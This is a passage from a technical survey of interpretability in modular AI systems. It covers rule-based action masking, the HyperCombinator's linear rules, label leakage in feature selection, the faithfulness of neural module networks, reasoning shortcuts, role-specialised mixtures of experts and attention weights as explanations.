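Here Λ_a is 0 if a rule forbids action a and 1 otherwise. Suppose that when the agent is in front of the lava, the blend gives probability 0.6 to "forward", 0.3 to "left" and 0.1 to "right". The rule sets "forward" to zero, and rescaling raises "left" to 0.75 and "right" to 0.25.

The agent didn't go forward because there was lava in front of it and a rule forbids moving forward into lava. This explanation doesn't involve any learned weights, and we can check it by reading the rule and confirming that the lava was there. We can also calculate from the blend that, without the rule, the agent would have gone forward with a probability of 0.6.

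This explains only why the agent didn't move forward. Its choice of left over right still depends on the blend. A triggered rule also doesn't always change what the agent does. If the blend had given "forward" a probability of 0.001, the rule would still have forbidden it, but the agent would almost certainly have turned without the rule. A good log would therefore include the probability that the mask removed.

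Prohibitions suit this mechanism better than instructions do. As a strict constraint, "move towards the door" would rule out every detour, and it could conflict with "move towards the key" whenever both were in view. Wolf and Musolesi state that masking brings the share of unsafe actions to zero if the rules cover every dangerous case, but this follows from the formula and isn't an experimental result. AMRL took the fewest unsafe actions during training in one experiment, with KIAN close behind, but that experiment used soft selection without the mask.

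*The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of Minigrid agents that draw on a graph of facts, compares masking with two other ways to give an agent outside knowledge: adding it to the agent's input and using it to adjust the reward. In those two methods, the knowledge passes into a trained network and can't be identified separately when the agent acts. Masking keeps it identifiable because each excluded action corresponds to a rule that someone wrote.

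The rule's condition is easy to check in Minigrid because every cell has a label such as "lava" or "wall". The household robot would have to recognise a staircase through its cameras. If it mistook a dark carpet for the top of a staircase, "a rule forbids driving towards stairs" would still faithfully explain why it stopped, but the explanation would also need to mention the mistake.

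## A control agent that picks one linear rule at each step

In AMRL, an explanation often ends at a neural module that nobody can read. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) describes the HyperCombinator, an agent whose modules are all readable linear rules. Each rule multiplies each measurement of the robot's state by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Only the selector is a neural network, so the agent shows how much readable modules can explain when the selector is opaque.

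### Eight rules and a neural selector

The HyperCombinator controls simulated robots. Its input is a list of physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, and its output is a command for each motor. At each step it works as follows:

1. The selector computes a score for every rule from the whole list of measurements.
2. The agent takes the rule with the highest score and looks up its coefficients.
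3. It multiplies each measurement by its coefficient, adds the products to a constant that all the rules share, and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

The designer fixes the number of rules in advance, usually at 8 or 64. The selector learns through Gumbel-softmax sampling, which adds randomness only when the training algorithm updates the policy. When the agent acts, it always uses the top-scoring rule, whereas AMRL's hard selector chose partly by chance.

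Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that an interpretable agent of this kind should ideally have:

| Property | What it requires | HyperCombinator |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | It is easy to understand how the chosen rule turns the input into an action | Yes |
| Assignation transparency | It is easy to understand how the input leads to the choice of rule | No |
| Separation | The agent uses a single rule at each step, during and after training | Yes |
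| Counterfactual reasoning | One can compare the chosen rule with the others | Yes |
| Generalisation | The rules carry over to similar inputs | In practice |
| Causality | One can justify each feature's causal influence on success | No |

Both failures come from the selector, as Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge. They conclude that their approach doesn't fully explain why the agent took an action.

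The restriction to a few rules costs surprisingly little. They tested the agent on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots, and compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common training method that uses an ordinary neural policy. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Agent | Score | 95% confidence interval |
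|---|---|---|
| HyperCombinator, 8 rules | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |
| HyperCombinator, 64 rules | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
| SAC | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 |

These figures are for one million training steps. In a longer test on a running robot, the HyperCombinator led at first, but SAC overtook it after about a million steps. The performance gap was also larger in mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. The agent with 64 rules performed well in all four mazes, but every version of the HyperCombinator needed more training than the neural agent and failed more often.

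### What the sequence of choices shows

With eight rules, every coefficient fits on one page. In one task, the agent must swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The rule it mostly uses for balancing has a negative coefficient for the cart's speed, so it pushes left when the cart rolls right. Two other rules have almost the same coefficients as each other, so a reader can tell without running them that choosing one over the other makes little difference.

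The order of the choices is informative too. On the running robot, the agent keeps one rule for several steps, moves to the next, and repeats the series with each stride. In one maze, it alternates between rules 0 and 1 to walk straight and between rules 2 and 3 to turn. It began one episode with the turning rules, and a video confirmed that the robot had started facing the wrong way.

Such patterns don't always appear, and they can fade. An agent with 64 rules crossed the U-shaped maze in 410 steps after half a million training steps and in 252 steps after two million, but its sequence of choices became much harder to read. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the maze, or that the cause may be the training objective, which includes a bonus for spreading the choices over many rules. If the bonus is responsible, some of the switching in the plots is unrelated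 to the demands of the task. Another agent, with 16 rules, reached the goal of a different maze with no visible pattern in its choices.

They also replaced the running robot's actions with random ones for 100 steps. Afterwards the agent returned to its usual cycle of rules. This shows that the cycle survives a disturbance, but it doesn't show whether the robot needs those particular rules in that order. To find out, one could force the agent to use rule 3 whenever the selector picks rule 2 and measure how far the robot gets.

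### A coefficient of zero

The chosen rule's coefficients show exactly how the agent turned its measurements into an action, but they can omit the measurement that mattered most. Wabartha and Pineau point out that a measurement can help determine which coefficients the agent uses even when its own coefficient is zero.

Take an invented robot that moves left and right along a corridor. It measures the distance p to a charging station in metres (positive if the station is to the right), its speed v to the right, and its battery level b between 0 and 1. It has two rules:

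rule 1: force = 0.5p − v + 0b

rule 2: force = −0.5p − v + 0b

The selector picks rule 1 if the battery level is below 0.2 and rule 2 otherwise, but the reader doesn't know this. The station is 2 metres to the right, and the robot is rolling right at 0.4 metres per second.

| Battery level | Chosen rule | Part from p | Part from v | Part from b | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Rule 1 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.6 (right) |
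| 0.25 | Rule 2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.4 (left) |

A change in the battery level alone can reverse the robot's direction, yet both rules give it a coefficient of zero. Someone who read only the coefficients would conclude that the robot ignores its battery. A common check, changing each measurement slightly and watching the output, would also miss this effect, because going from 0.15 to 0.16 changes nothing. The effect appears only when the battery level crosses the boundary at 0.2, and the rules don't show where that boundary is.

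A rule's coefficients can also mislead about features the rule includes. Suppose the selector switches from rule 1 to rule 2 whenever the station is more than 3 metres away. Increasing the distance from 2 to 4 metres then changes the force from +0.6 to −2.4, even though the positive coefficient of p in rule 1 suggests that a larger distance would push the robot harder to the right.

Some conclusions hold even if the selector is opaque. When the robot is at the station, p is zero and both rules give a force of −v, so the robot brakes there whichever rule the selector picks. In any state, a HyperCombinator with eight rules has at most eight possible settings for its motors (apart from the random noise it adds to explore during training). An engineer can calculate all of them and check that none is dangerous, which may be the best practical reason to want readable modules.

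Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a related result for methods that explain predictions by selecting features. In these methods, a selector picks a few features of each input, and a second network, the predictor, must predict the answer from those features alone. The two networks train together, with a penalty for each selected feature. Suppose one feature determines which of the others are relevant, with a different set for each branch. The best solution under this training leaves out the branching feature, because the predictor can infer the branch from which features it receives.

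Their example is a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The explanation would list the scan or the X-ray, but not the blood test that determined which one was used. In experiments on artificial data, the branching feature mattered in every case, but two popular methods, L2X and INVASE, selected it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases. The theory predicts that they would never select it, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and to L2X being allowed to select more features than it needed.

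### When the selector makes the whole decision

In the corridor, the agent's action depends on both the selector and the rules. The simpler we make the rules, the more the action depends on the selector. In the simplest case, each module always returns the same action, so an agent with the actions "left", "right" and "forward" has three modules, and the selector's choice alone determines what the agent does. Saying that the agent turned left because the left module was chosen then only repeats that it turned left.

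This empty explanation passes two of the three tests for a selector's choice. The module's name is accurate, since the left module only turns left. The choice also makes a difference, because the agent would never turn left without that module. The explanation fails only the third test, which is whether anyone can understand the choice itself. One could describe any neural policy with a list of actions this way by calling its action probabilities selection weights.

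A selector can make the decision itself, even if its modules look more substantial. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers, the selector can convey the answer by selecting at most one feature. It computes the answer and encodes it in the position of the selected feature, which the predictor learns to decode.

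They found this in practice with L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X showed its predictor only one of the 784 pixels in each image, yet identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. A single pixel can't reveal which digit someone wrote. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to an evaluator that had trained on random selections of pixels and so had no code to learn. It identified 11.4 per cent, about as many as guessing would. *Have We Learned to Explain?* also describes a remedy, which is to train the predictor on random selections too. This method needed more pixels, but the evaluator identified 86.7 per cent of the digits from them.

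*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the idea formally. A selector leaks the label if, once we know the values of the selected features, also knowing that the selector chose them changes the probability of the label.

Jethani and colleagues warn that the problem extends to models that output the coefficients of a linear rule for each input, because the coefficients can encode the answer. The HyperCombinator's selector also outputs coefficients, but it can choose from only 8 or 64 sets. Eight sets can't encode every useful combination of motor commands, so the rules probably contribute to the robot's success. It's unclear how much, because a robot might run fairly well on a well-timed cycle of eight fixed pushes. One could test this by replacing each rule with its average action, keeping the selector, and measuring the loss in reward. If the loss were small,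 the coefficients would explain very little of the robot's success.

### Ordinary networks also select linear rules

A similar comparison exists for image recognition. It starts from the fact that many ordinary neural networks are already selections among linear rules. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Here is a network with two such units:

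f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 3)

If x is negative, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 3, only the first unit is on, so the output is x. Above 3 both are on, and the output is 6 − x. The network therefore selects one of three linear rules.

Wabartha and Pineau found that a neural policy used around 950 different linear rules in an episode of 1,000 steps. When they shrank the network, its performance fell well before it used few enough rules for a person to read. On the running robot, small networks needed at least 200 rules per episode to reach a return of 700, while larger ones reached about 800. Networks that everyone considers opaque also have selectable linear parts, so the HyperCombinator's advantage is that its rules are few and recur often.

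Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, divide a ReLU network differently, treating every path through it, with one unit from each layer, as an expert. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units has 65,536 such paths. A path contributes only if all its units are on, and its contribution is then a linear function of the input. They prove that the contributions of the active paths add up exactly to the network's output. They also show that a path can be active over separate ranges of input, which makes the selection hard to interpret. In one small network, a path is active when the input lies between 0.5 and 1.5, inactive just above that, and active again between 2.5 and 3.5.

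They then built networks with simpler selection and trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

| Network | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 72.2 |
| Simpler selection, linear experts | 73.2 |
| Simpler selection, constant experts | 72.2 |
| Linear network without selection | 40.8 |

The photograph affects only which of the constant experts are active. Using constant experts lowers accuracy by one percentage point, whereas removing the selection lowers it by more than thirty. In these networks, nearly everything that matters about the image passes through the selection, so reading the experts would reveal almost nothing about why the network recognised a ship. The result may not carry over to the HyperCombinator, which uses only one of eight rules at a time, while these networks add up many active paths.

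### Limiting what each module can see

Another way to make modules more informative is to restrict their inputs. A module that receives only temperature readings can't respond to anything else, even if it is a neural network. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, use this idea to classify texts, medical samples and students on online courses. In one version of their system, a person first sorts the features into groups with understandable names. Each group has its own expert, which sees only the features in that group, and a selector gives the groups their weights. The output is

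G₁(x) f₁(x₁) + G₂(x) f₂(x₂) + … + Gₖ(x) fₖ(xₖ)

where xᵢ contains the features of group i, fᵢ is that group's expert, and Gᵢ(x) is its selection weight. During training all the weights stay above zero, so selection is soft. In use, the system sets small weights to zero, and the experts for those groups contribute nothing.

The restriction didn't reduce accuracy much and sometimes increased it. On a breast cancer dataset, the grouped version classified 94.9 per cent of the samples correctly, against 89.7 per cent for an ordinary network. On news articles, the two were about equally accurate.

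Swamy and colleagues write that their models support statements that a prediction was made "because and only because" the input belonged to certain categories. The formula doesn't justify "only", because each expert's weight depends on the complete input x, even though the expert itself depends on xᵢ. Suppose the system predicts that a student will fail, and the only active group is "regularity". The selector may have switched off the other groups because the student never posted in the forum. Forum activity would then have affected the prediction even though the explanation excludes its group, just as the battery level did in the corridor. One can test for this by changing the features in the inactive groups and checking whether the selection changes.

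*Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Mixture of Experts for High-Dimensional Spatio-Temporal Data* (2026) has the same gap. Each expert processes its own subset of features, which is supposed to make the attributions "confound-free", but the selector takes the time-average of the whole input. A stricter design would compute each expert's weight from that expert's features alone. An inactive expert's features would still have caused its inactivity, but they could no longer affect the other experts' weights.

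The names of the groups also need checking. For the news articles, Swamy and colleagues assigned words to ten groups based on a library classification. The "Language" group was active far more often than most. They suspect it is a catch-all for words that fit none of the categories well, in which case an explanation that cites "Language" means something close to "other".

In a survey of 56 teachers, explanations from a version that selects individual features received the highest overall rating, 3.78 out of 5. Two other interpretable designs received 3.38 and 3.20. The ratings show that the explanations are plausible, but not that the "only because" claim is true.

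### Making the selector readable

The most direct solution is to replace the neural selector with one a person can follow. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to control simulated robot arms. The tree applies a series of tests to the robot's state to choose one of a fixed set of skills, which then runs for several steps. During training the tree is soft, meaning that each test combines all the measurements and leads left or right with some probability. Wen and colleagues then train a simpler tree with definite branches to imitate it. They report that performance was comparable to neural methods on long manipulation tasks and that simplifying the tree improved it.

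SkillTree's weakness is the opposite of the HyperCombinator's. A reader can trace why the tree chose skill 7, but skill 7 is a list of numbers that a neural network translates into movements. The reader has to watch the arm to learn what the skill means.

*BlendRL* (2024) describes a similar compromise for video games. Its agent mixes a neural policy with a policy made of logical rules. The function that weights the two can also be made of logical rules, which a language model writes. A reader can then see why the neural policy got most of the weight in a given situation, but not why that policy selected a particular action, such as jumping.

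Making both parts readable seems to be harder. Wabartha and Pineau compared the HyperCombinator with π-PRL, an earlier method that learns a tree with a linear rule at the end of each branch. On the running robot, π-PRL's average return stayed below 400, even with 15 times as much training data. The tree may not be the cause, because a neural policy trained with the same learning algorithm also levelled off just below 400. When Wabartha and Pineau trained the tree with SAC instead, it did better but still appeared to fall behind the HyperCombinator after the first 200,000 steps. That tree was also soft, meaning it blended the rules from all its branches, so it lacked the strict choice that makes the HyperCombinator's log clear. These results come from one task, and a better tree might close the gap.

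It may be easier to keep the neural selector and fit a small tree to its choices after training. For the corridor robot, the tree would only need to check whether the battery level is below 0.2. For a real robot, the share of steps on which the tree and the selector agree would measure how well the tree explains the choices. Even with high agreement, the tree might be wrong at important steps. When Wabartha and Pineau trained small networks to imitate a successful neural agent on the running task, the networks learned to match its actions more closely but failed at running, possibly because they made mistakes at a few critical moments. A second test would therefore use the tree in place of the selector and check whether the robot still runs.

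## Neural module networks: when a module does not do what its name says

With the HyperCombinator, a reader can follow every rule but not the selector. Neural module networks reverse the problem. Their selector writes its choice as a short program made of familiar words, but each word stands for a trained neural network. For example, the selector turns the question "How many black dogs are there?" into

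count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

The innermost module runs first. "Find" should locate every dog in the photograph, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should return their number. The program completely explains the answer if each module does what its name suggests.

### Where the names come from

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for answering questions about images. A standard grammar parser reduces a question like "Is there a circle next to a square?" to is(circle, next-to(square)), and fixed rules assign a module to each part. Many modules pass on a heat map that marks the relevant regions of the image. The modules train together on images, questions and final answers, without labels for the heat maps. Andreas and colleagues write that specialisation "arises naturally from the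 training objective".

The full system also has a network outside the program that takes only the question as input. This network can favour "brown" as the colour of a bear without using the image, and its influence does not appear in the program.

In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a learned selector that outputs one module name at a time. The selector learns from example programs, which it imitates, and from whether the final answers are right. They say they named the modules for their "potential functionality" and did not restrict what each one learned. The "exist" and "count" modules have the same structure, so only training can make them do different things.

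### Checking the modules one at a time

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules do what their names describe. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name. Earlier work had mostly checked a few examples by eye.

They used two tasks. In NLVR2, the network receives two photographs and a sentence, such as "All the dogs are black", and classifies the sentence as true or false. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as "find" and "filter" give each box a probability of belonging to their output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each of these modules should have selected. The faithfulness score is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of selected boxes that are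 right) with recall (the share of right boxes that the module selected). The detector misses some objects, so the highest possible score is 0.89.

The second task, DROP, consists of questions about passages on football games and historical events. Here most modules spread their probability over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the correct phrases for 215 questions. The score is

I = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ)

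where Pᵢ is the total probability that the module gives to the words of the i-th correct phrase. Lower is better. Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns. A "find" module that divides its probability equally among them scores 3.3, which is the best possible score for three phrases. A module that gives 0.98 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others scores 9.2. The best possible score rises with the number of phrases, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

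Subramanian and colleagues gave the visual network the correct program for every sentence, including which words each module should use, so its failures can't come from the choice of modules. They also supplied the correct programs when they measured the faithfulness of the DROP network, which otherwise generates its own.

The basic visual network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, close to the 71.7 per cent for LXMERT, the network without modules that it builds on. Its faithfulness score was only 0.11. Across all the examples, about 7 per cent of the boxes that its modules selected were right, and the modules found 29 per cent of the boxes that the experts had drawn. Someone who read the program would see the correct choice of modules, and often a correct answer, but would be mostly wrong about what the modules did in between.

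The score has some limitations. Subramanian and colleagues generated the programs automatically, and some are needlessly complicated. The score also depends on the averaging method. The basic network gets between 0.11 and 0.39, although it comes last with every method they tried.

A more basic problem is that the score counts every wrong output as unfaithful. A "find" module that looks for dogs and misses one in the shadows is still doing what its name says, but badly. In the error analysis, find[dogs] scored 0.71 on average and find[safety pin] 0.05, probably because safety pins are rare in the data. In other examples, however, modules do take over each other's work. In one, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet "count" returned the correct number.

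### How one module takes over another's work

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, two of them black. Three different networks could run the same program and reach the same answer:

| Network | Output of find[dogs] | Output of filter[black] | Output of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules work as named | All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| "Find" also filters | The two black dogs | The same two dogs | 2 |
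| "Count" does everything | Arbitrary boxes | Arbitrary boxes | 2 |

Training on final answers compares only the last column with the truth, so the training signal does not favor the first network over the others.

Asking other questions may not expose the second network. "How many dogs are there?" becomes count(find[dogs]), and if "find" always returned only black dogs, the network would answer 2 instead of 3. But the modules receive each word as a vector from a large pretrained network, and that vector also reflects the surrounding words. The vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can therefore encode the colour, which lets "find" return black dogs for one question and all dogs for the other. Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture. They suspect that the vector also encoded the word "eating" from the rest of the sentence, and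 none of the llamas were eating.

The third network is possible if "count" is flexible enough. In the basic network, "count" receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to recognise the objects itself. "Find" and "filter" then get little useful feedback from a wrong count.

What a module does also depends on which other modules are available. In DROP, the program for a question about the longest touchdown should find all the touchdowns and then sort them by length. Without a sorting module, the program shrinks to find[touchdown], and "find" has to pick out the longest one itself.

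A catch-all module causes a different problem. One version of the DROP network has an "extract-answer" module, which predicts the answer directly from the passage. When the selector picks it, the program has a single step that doesn't explain how the network reached the answer, and the more interpretable modules learn nothing from that question. Training on such questions also shifts the reasoning into the text encoder that all the modules share.

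### The remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy for an overly capable "count" is to make it simpler. One version adds up the probabilities of the boxes. It can't recognise anything, so a wrong total pushes training to improve "find" and "filter". But it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each as one dog. A graph-based version with fewer than 300 learned numbers discounts overlapping and unlikely boxes, and it doesn't receive the visual features either.

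To stop information leaking through the word vectors, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module is not supposed to use. They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset, with the correct boxes labelled.

| Network on NLVR2 | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count (basic network) | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
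| Graph-based count | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph-based count, other words blanked out | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Graph-based count, labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph-based count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The best combination lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and reaches a little over half of the maximum of 0.89. Labelled boxes do not lower accuracy, but someone has to draw them.

On DROP, simple heuristics extracted the numbers and dates that some modules should return. Training on these as labels for intermediate results improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. A network without sorting and comparison modules did worse than the network trained on these labels, scoring 8.4 for faithfulness and 63.8 for its answers. In a version trained without example programs, removing the catch-all module improved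 faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on longer or unfamiliar programs. On DROP, however, Subramanian and colleagues trained the network on questions about maximums and tested it on minimums, with a similar split for "greater than" and "less than", and labels for intermediate results raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithfulness may therefore improve performance on some tasks, but the argument for it can't depend on better performance.

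### Making questions agree with each other

"Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both require find[field goals], so the module should return the same phrases for both. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, penalised the network during training whenever the module returned different phrases. This requires neither labels for the correct phrases nor an answer to the second question, so a template can generate the second question, such as "What were the field goals?"

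On part of DROP, the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5, just above the 72.8 of a comparable network without modules. The faithfulness score, where lower is better, fell from 46.3 to 13.0. These faithfulness scores are much higher than the earlier ones, so only the change is informative. The improved modules also performed better on programs that were absent from the training data, although the test sets were small.

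A further experiment shows that a network can easily satisfy such a constraint in the wrong way. When Gupta and colleagues paired only the questions about maximums and counts, the faithfulness score barely changed, from 110.4 to 99.2. For a question about the longest field goal, "find" could still return only that field goal, as long as it did the same for the template question paired with it. When they added questions about the shortest field goal, which share that template question, returning one field goal no longer worked for all of them. The faithfulness score fell to 25.9, and the answer score on counting questions rose to 58.8, from 36.2 without any pairing.

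### Correct reasoning over the wrong concepts

The same problem arises in systems that combine neural recognition with fixed logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls it a "reasoning shortcut", in which a model reaches correct answers through concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads digits from images, trained only on the constraint that two digits must add up to 3. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 satisfies this constraint, because 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 both equal 3. The addition rule is correct and readable, but the network misreads the digits, so it would answer 4 when given two images of a 1.

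A few labels can greatly improve concept recognition. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a method that compares new inputs with labelled examples needed only one example per concept. It raised the F1 score for recognising the concepts from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25 to 94 per cent on a second task.

Another solution is to use modules that can already do their jobs, like the unlock skill in AMRL. *Visual Programming* (2022) describes VisProg, in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision modules. VisProg displays the input and output of every step. The modules did not learn their jobs from the final answers, so "find" had no chance to learn to do the work of "filter" as well.

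Such modules still make mistakes, but a reader can locate them. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, in which most errors came from the vision modules and very few from the programs. In one example, the system had to say whether a picture contained a plastic laptop or chair. The laptop was plastic, but a module gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for it, which made the final answer wrong. The display faithfully explains that wrong answer and shows which step needs repair.

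The program can also be at fault. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when visual programming models answer correctly, their programs are still incorrect 33 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the manual check, which looked at the causes of errors. Even if every module does what its name says, a reader has to check whether the program fits the question.

### Roles for experts in a mixture

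More recent designs use the training objective to give each expert in a mixture a role, so nobody has to name the experts afterwards. The roles describe how different kinds of input, such as text and images, combine:

- A uniqueness expert handles information that only one kind of input contains.
- The redundancy expert handles information that all of them share.
- The synergy expert handles information that appears only when one combines them.

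Sarcasm is an example of synergy, because the words may be friendly and only the face shows the speaker means the opposite. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of the field, cites a single model that scored about 89 per cent on sarcasm when the inputs were redundant and about 24 per cent when the sarcasm came from the combination of inputs.

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) asked whether such roles make explanations more faithful. Each expert in their model scores every possible answer, and a selector blends the scores using soft weights. During training, the model also receives copies of each example in which random noise replaces one kind of input. The text expert's output, for instance, should change when noise replaces the text but not when it replaces the image.

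Their faithfulness test concerns explanations that rank the features of the input by importance. They replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured how far the score of the predicted answer fell, compared with replacing random features. The difference is the comprehensiveness gap. They also kept only the top-ranked features and measured how much better this preserved the score than keeping random ones, which gives the sufficiency gap. Larger gaps are better in both cases. The table shows the results on ENRICO, a collection of app screens with their wireframes:

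| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, no separation | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Roles only | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Separation only | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Roles and separation | 29.05 | 16.17 |

"Separation" is a penalty on similarity between the experts' internal representations. Kim and colleagues suspected that the experts overlap because they share the same encoders and the same final task, which would leave the roles as little more than labels. On ENRICO, the penalty reduced a standard measure of similarity between experts from 0.48 to 0.05, with almost no effect on performance. It also widened both gaps on medical records and on film posters with plot summaries.

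Roles alone brought no improvement on ENRICO. Whether they did harm is less clear, since these are averages over three runs and the 13.21 has a standard deviation of 2.94. The 29.05 is even less certain, with a standard deviation of 11.44. Kim and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty from 18 values, partly by its effect on the comprehensiveness gap, although they measured the final results on separate data. The gain may not require named roles either, since separation raised the comprehensiveness gap from 20.24 to 28.97 in an ordinary mixture without roles.

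These gaps show whether the highlighted features matter to the model, but not whether the synergy expert deals with synergy. To test that, Kim and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew the right role for every example. In the synergy examples, the answer depended on a combination of two signals, for instance on whether they differed. The model had four experts, so an even split would give each 25 per cent of the selection weight. Without separation, the expert with the right role received between 16 and 31 per cent, and the synergy expert did worst. With separation, the range was 27 to 42 per cent. Even then, most of the weight went to experts whose roles did not fit the example, so the selector's output does not reliably indicate the type of interaction.

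Stronger guidance at the start of training may make modules match their names better. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) built language models with four experts in each layer, called language, logic, social and world after networks in the human brain. They first trained the experts on a small curated dataset to bias each one towards its role, then trained the selector on the same data, and finally trained the whole model on a large general dataset. The experts stayed specialised after this last stage. The selector sent arithmetic to the logic expert and questions about other people's thoughts to the social expert. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them.

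The names fit much better here than in Subramanian and colleagues' basic network, at least for mathematics, but on two broader tests some groups of tasks depended on several experts at once. Removing an expert also shows only that the model needs it for a task, not which part of the task it performs. Removing "find" will ruin the count of black dogs whether "find" only finds dogs or has also taken over the work of "filter".

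## Attention weights as explanations, in text classifiers and a game-playing agent

An attention layer is a soft selector that weights parts of the input instead of modules. In a text classifier, for example, it gives every word of a film review a weight. People often display these weights as a heat map, with the heavily weighted words in bright colours. If "waste" is the brightest word in a review that the classifier calls negative, readers may conclude that the word caused that label. Researchers began to test this inference systematically in 2019, and many of their tests also make sense for a selector over modules.

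### How attention weights a text

A text classifier with attention usually works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each word into a vector h.
2. A scoring function compares each vector with a query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights α. In a question-answering system, the query represents the question.
3. The attention layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results: α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ.
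4. A final layer turns this sum into a prediction.

Take the invented text "boring but beautiful", and suppose each vector is a single number, negative for criticism and positive for praise:

| Word | Vector | Weight | Product | Other weight | Other product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | −4 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 0.375 | −1.5 |
| but | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| beautiful | +3 | 0.3 | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |

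Both sets of weights give a total of −1.5, which the final layer might turn into a 0.18 probability that the review is positive. Yet one heat map highlights "boring" and the other highlights "but". The invented door example has the same ambiguity, with modules in place of words.

The encoder adds a problem that the door did not have. A recurrent encoder reads the text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, and many classifiers read in both directions, so the vector at each position can contain information from any word in the text. In the example, the encoder could store the whole verdict, −1.5, at the position of "but". A weight of 1 on that position would give the same prediction as before, but the heat map would highlight a word that expresses no opinion. An attention weight therefore applies to the vector at a position, and only loosely to the word there.

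### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. Another is leave-one-out importance, the change in the prediction after deleting the word.

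They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they do so for half of the pairs. The table shows the average τ for film reviews (IMDb) and for messages about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), with both values where the two classes differ.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder |
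|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.65 and 0.66 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the weights and the gradient put about 68 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order. A τ of 0.08 means 54 of every 100, which is barely better than chance. The simple encoder processes each word separately, so no information moves between positions. Its τ values are much higher, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent encoder mixes information between positions.

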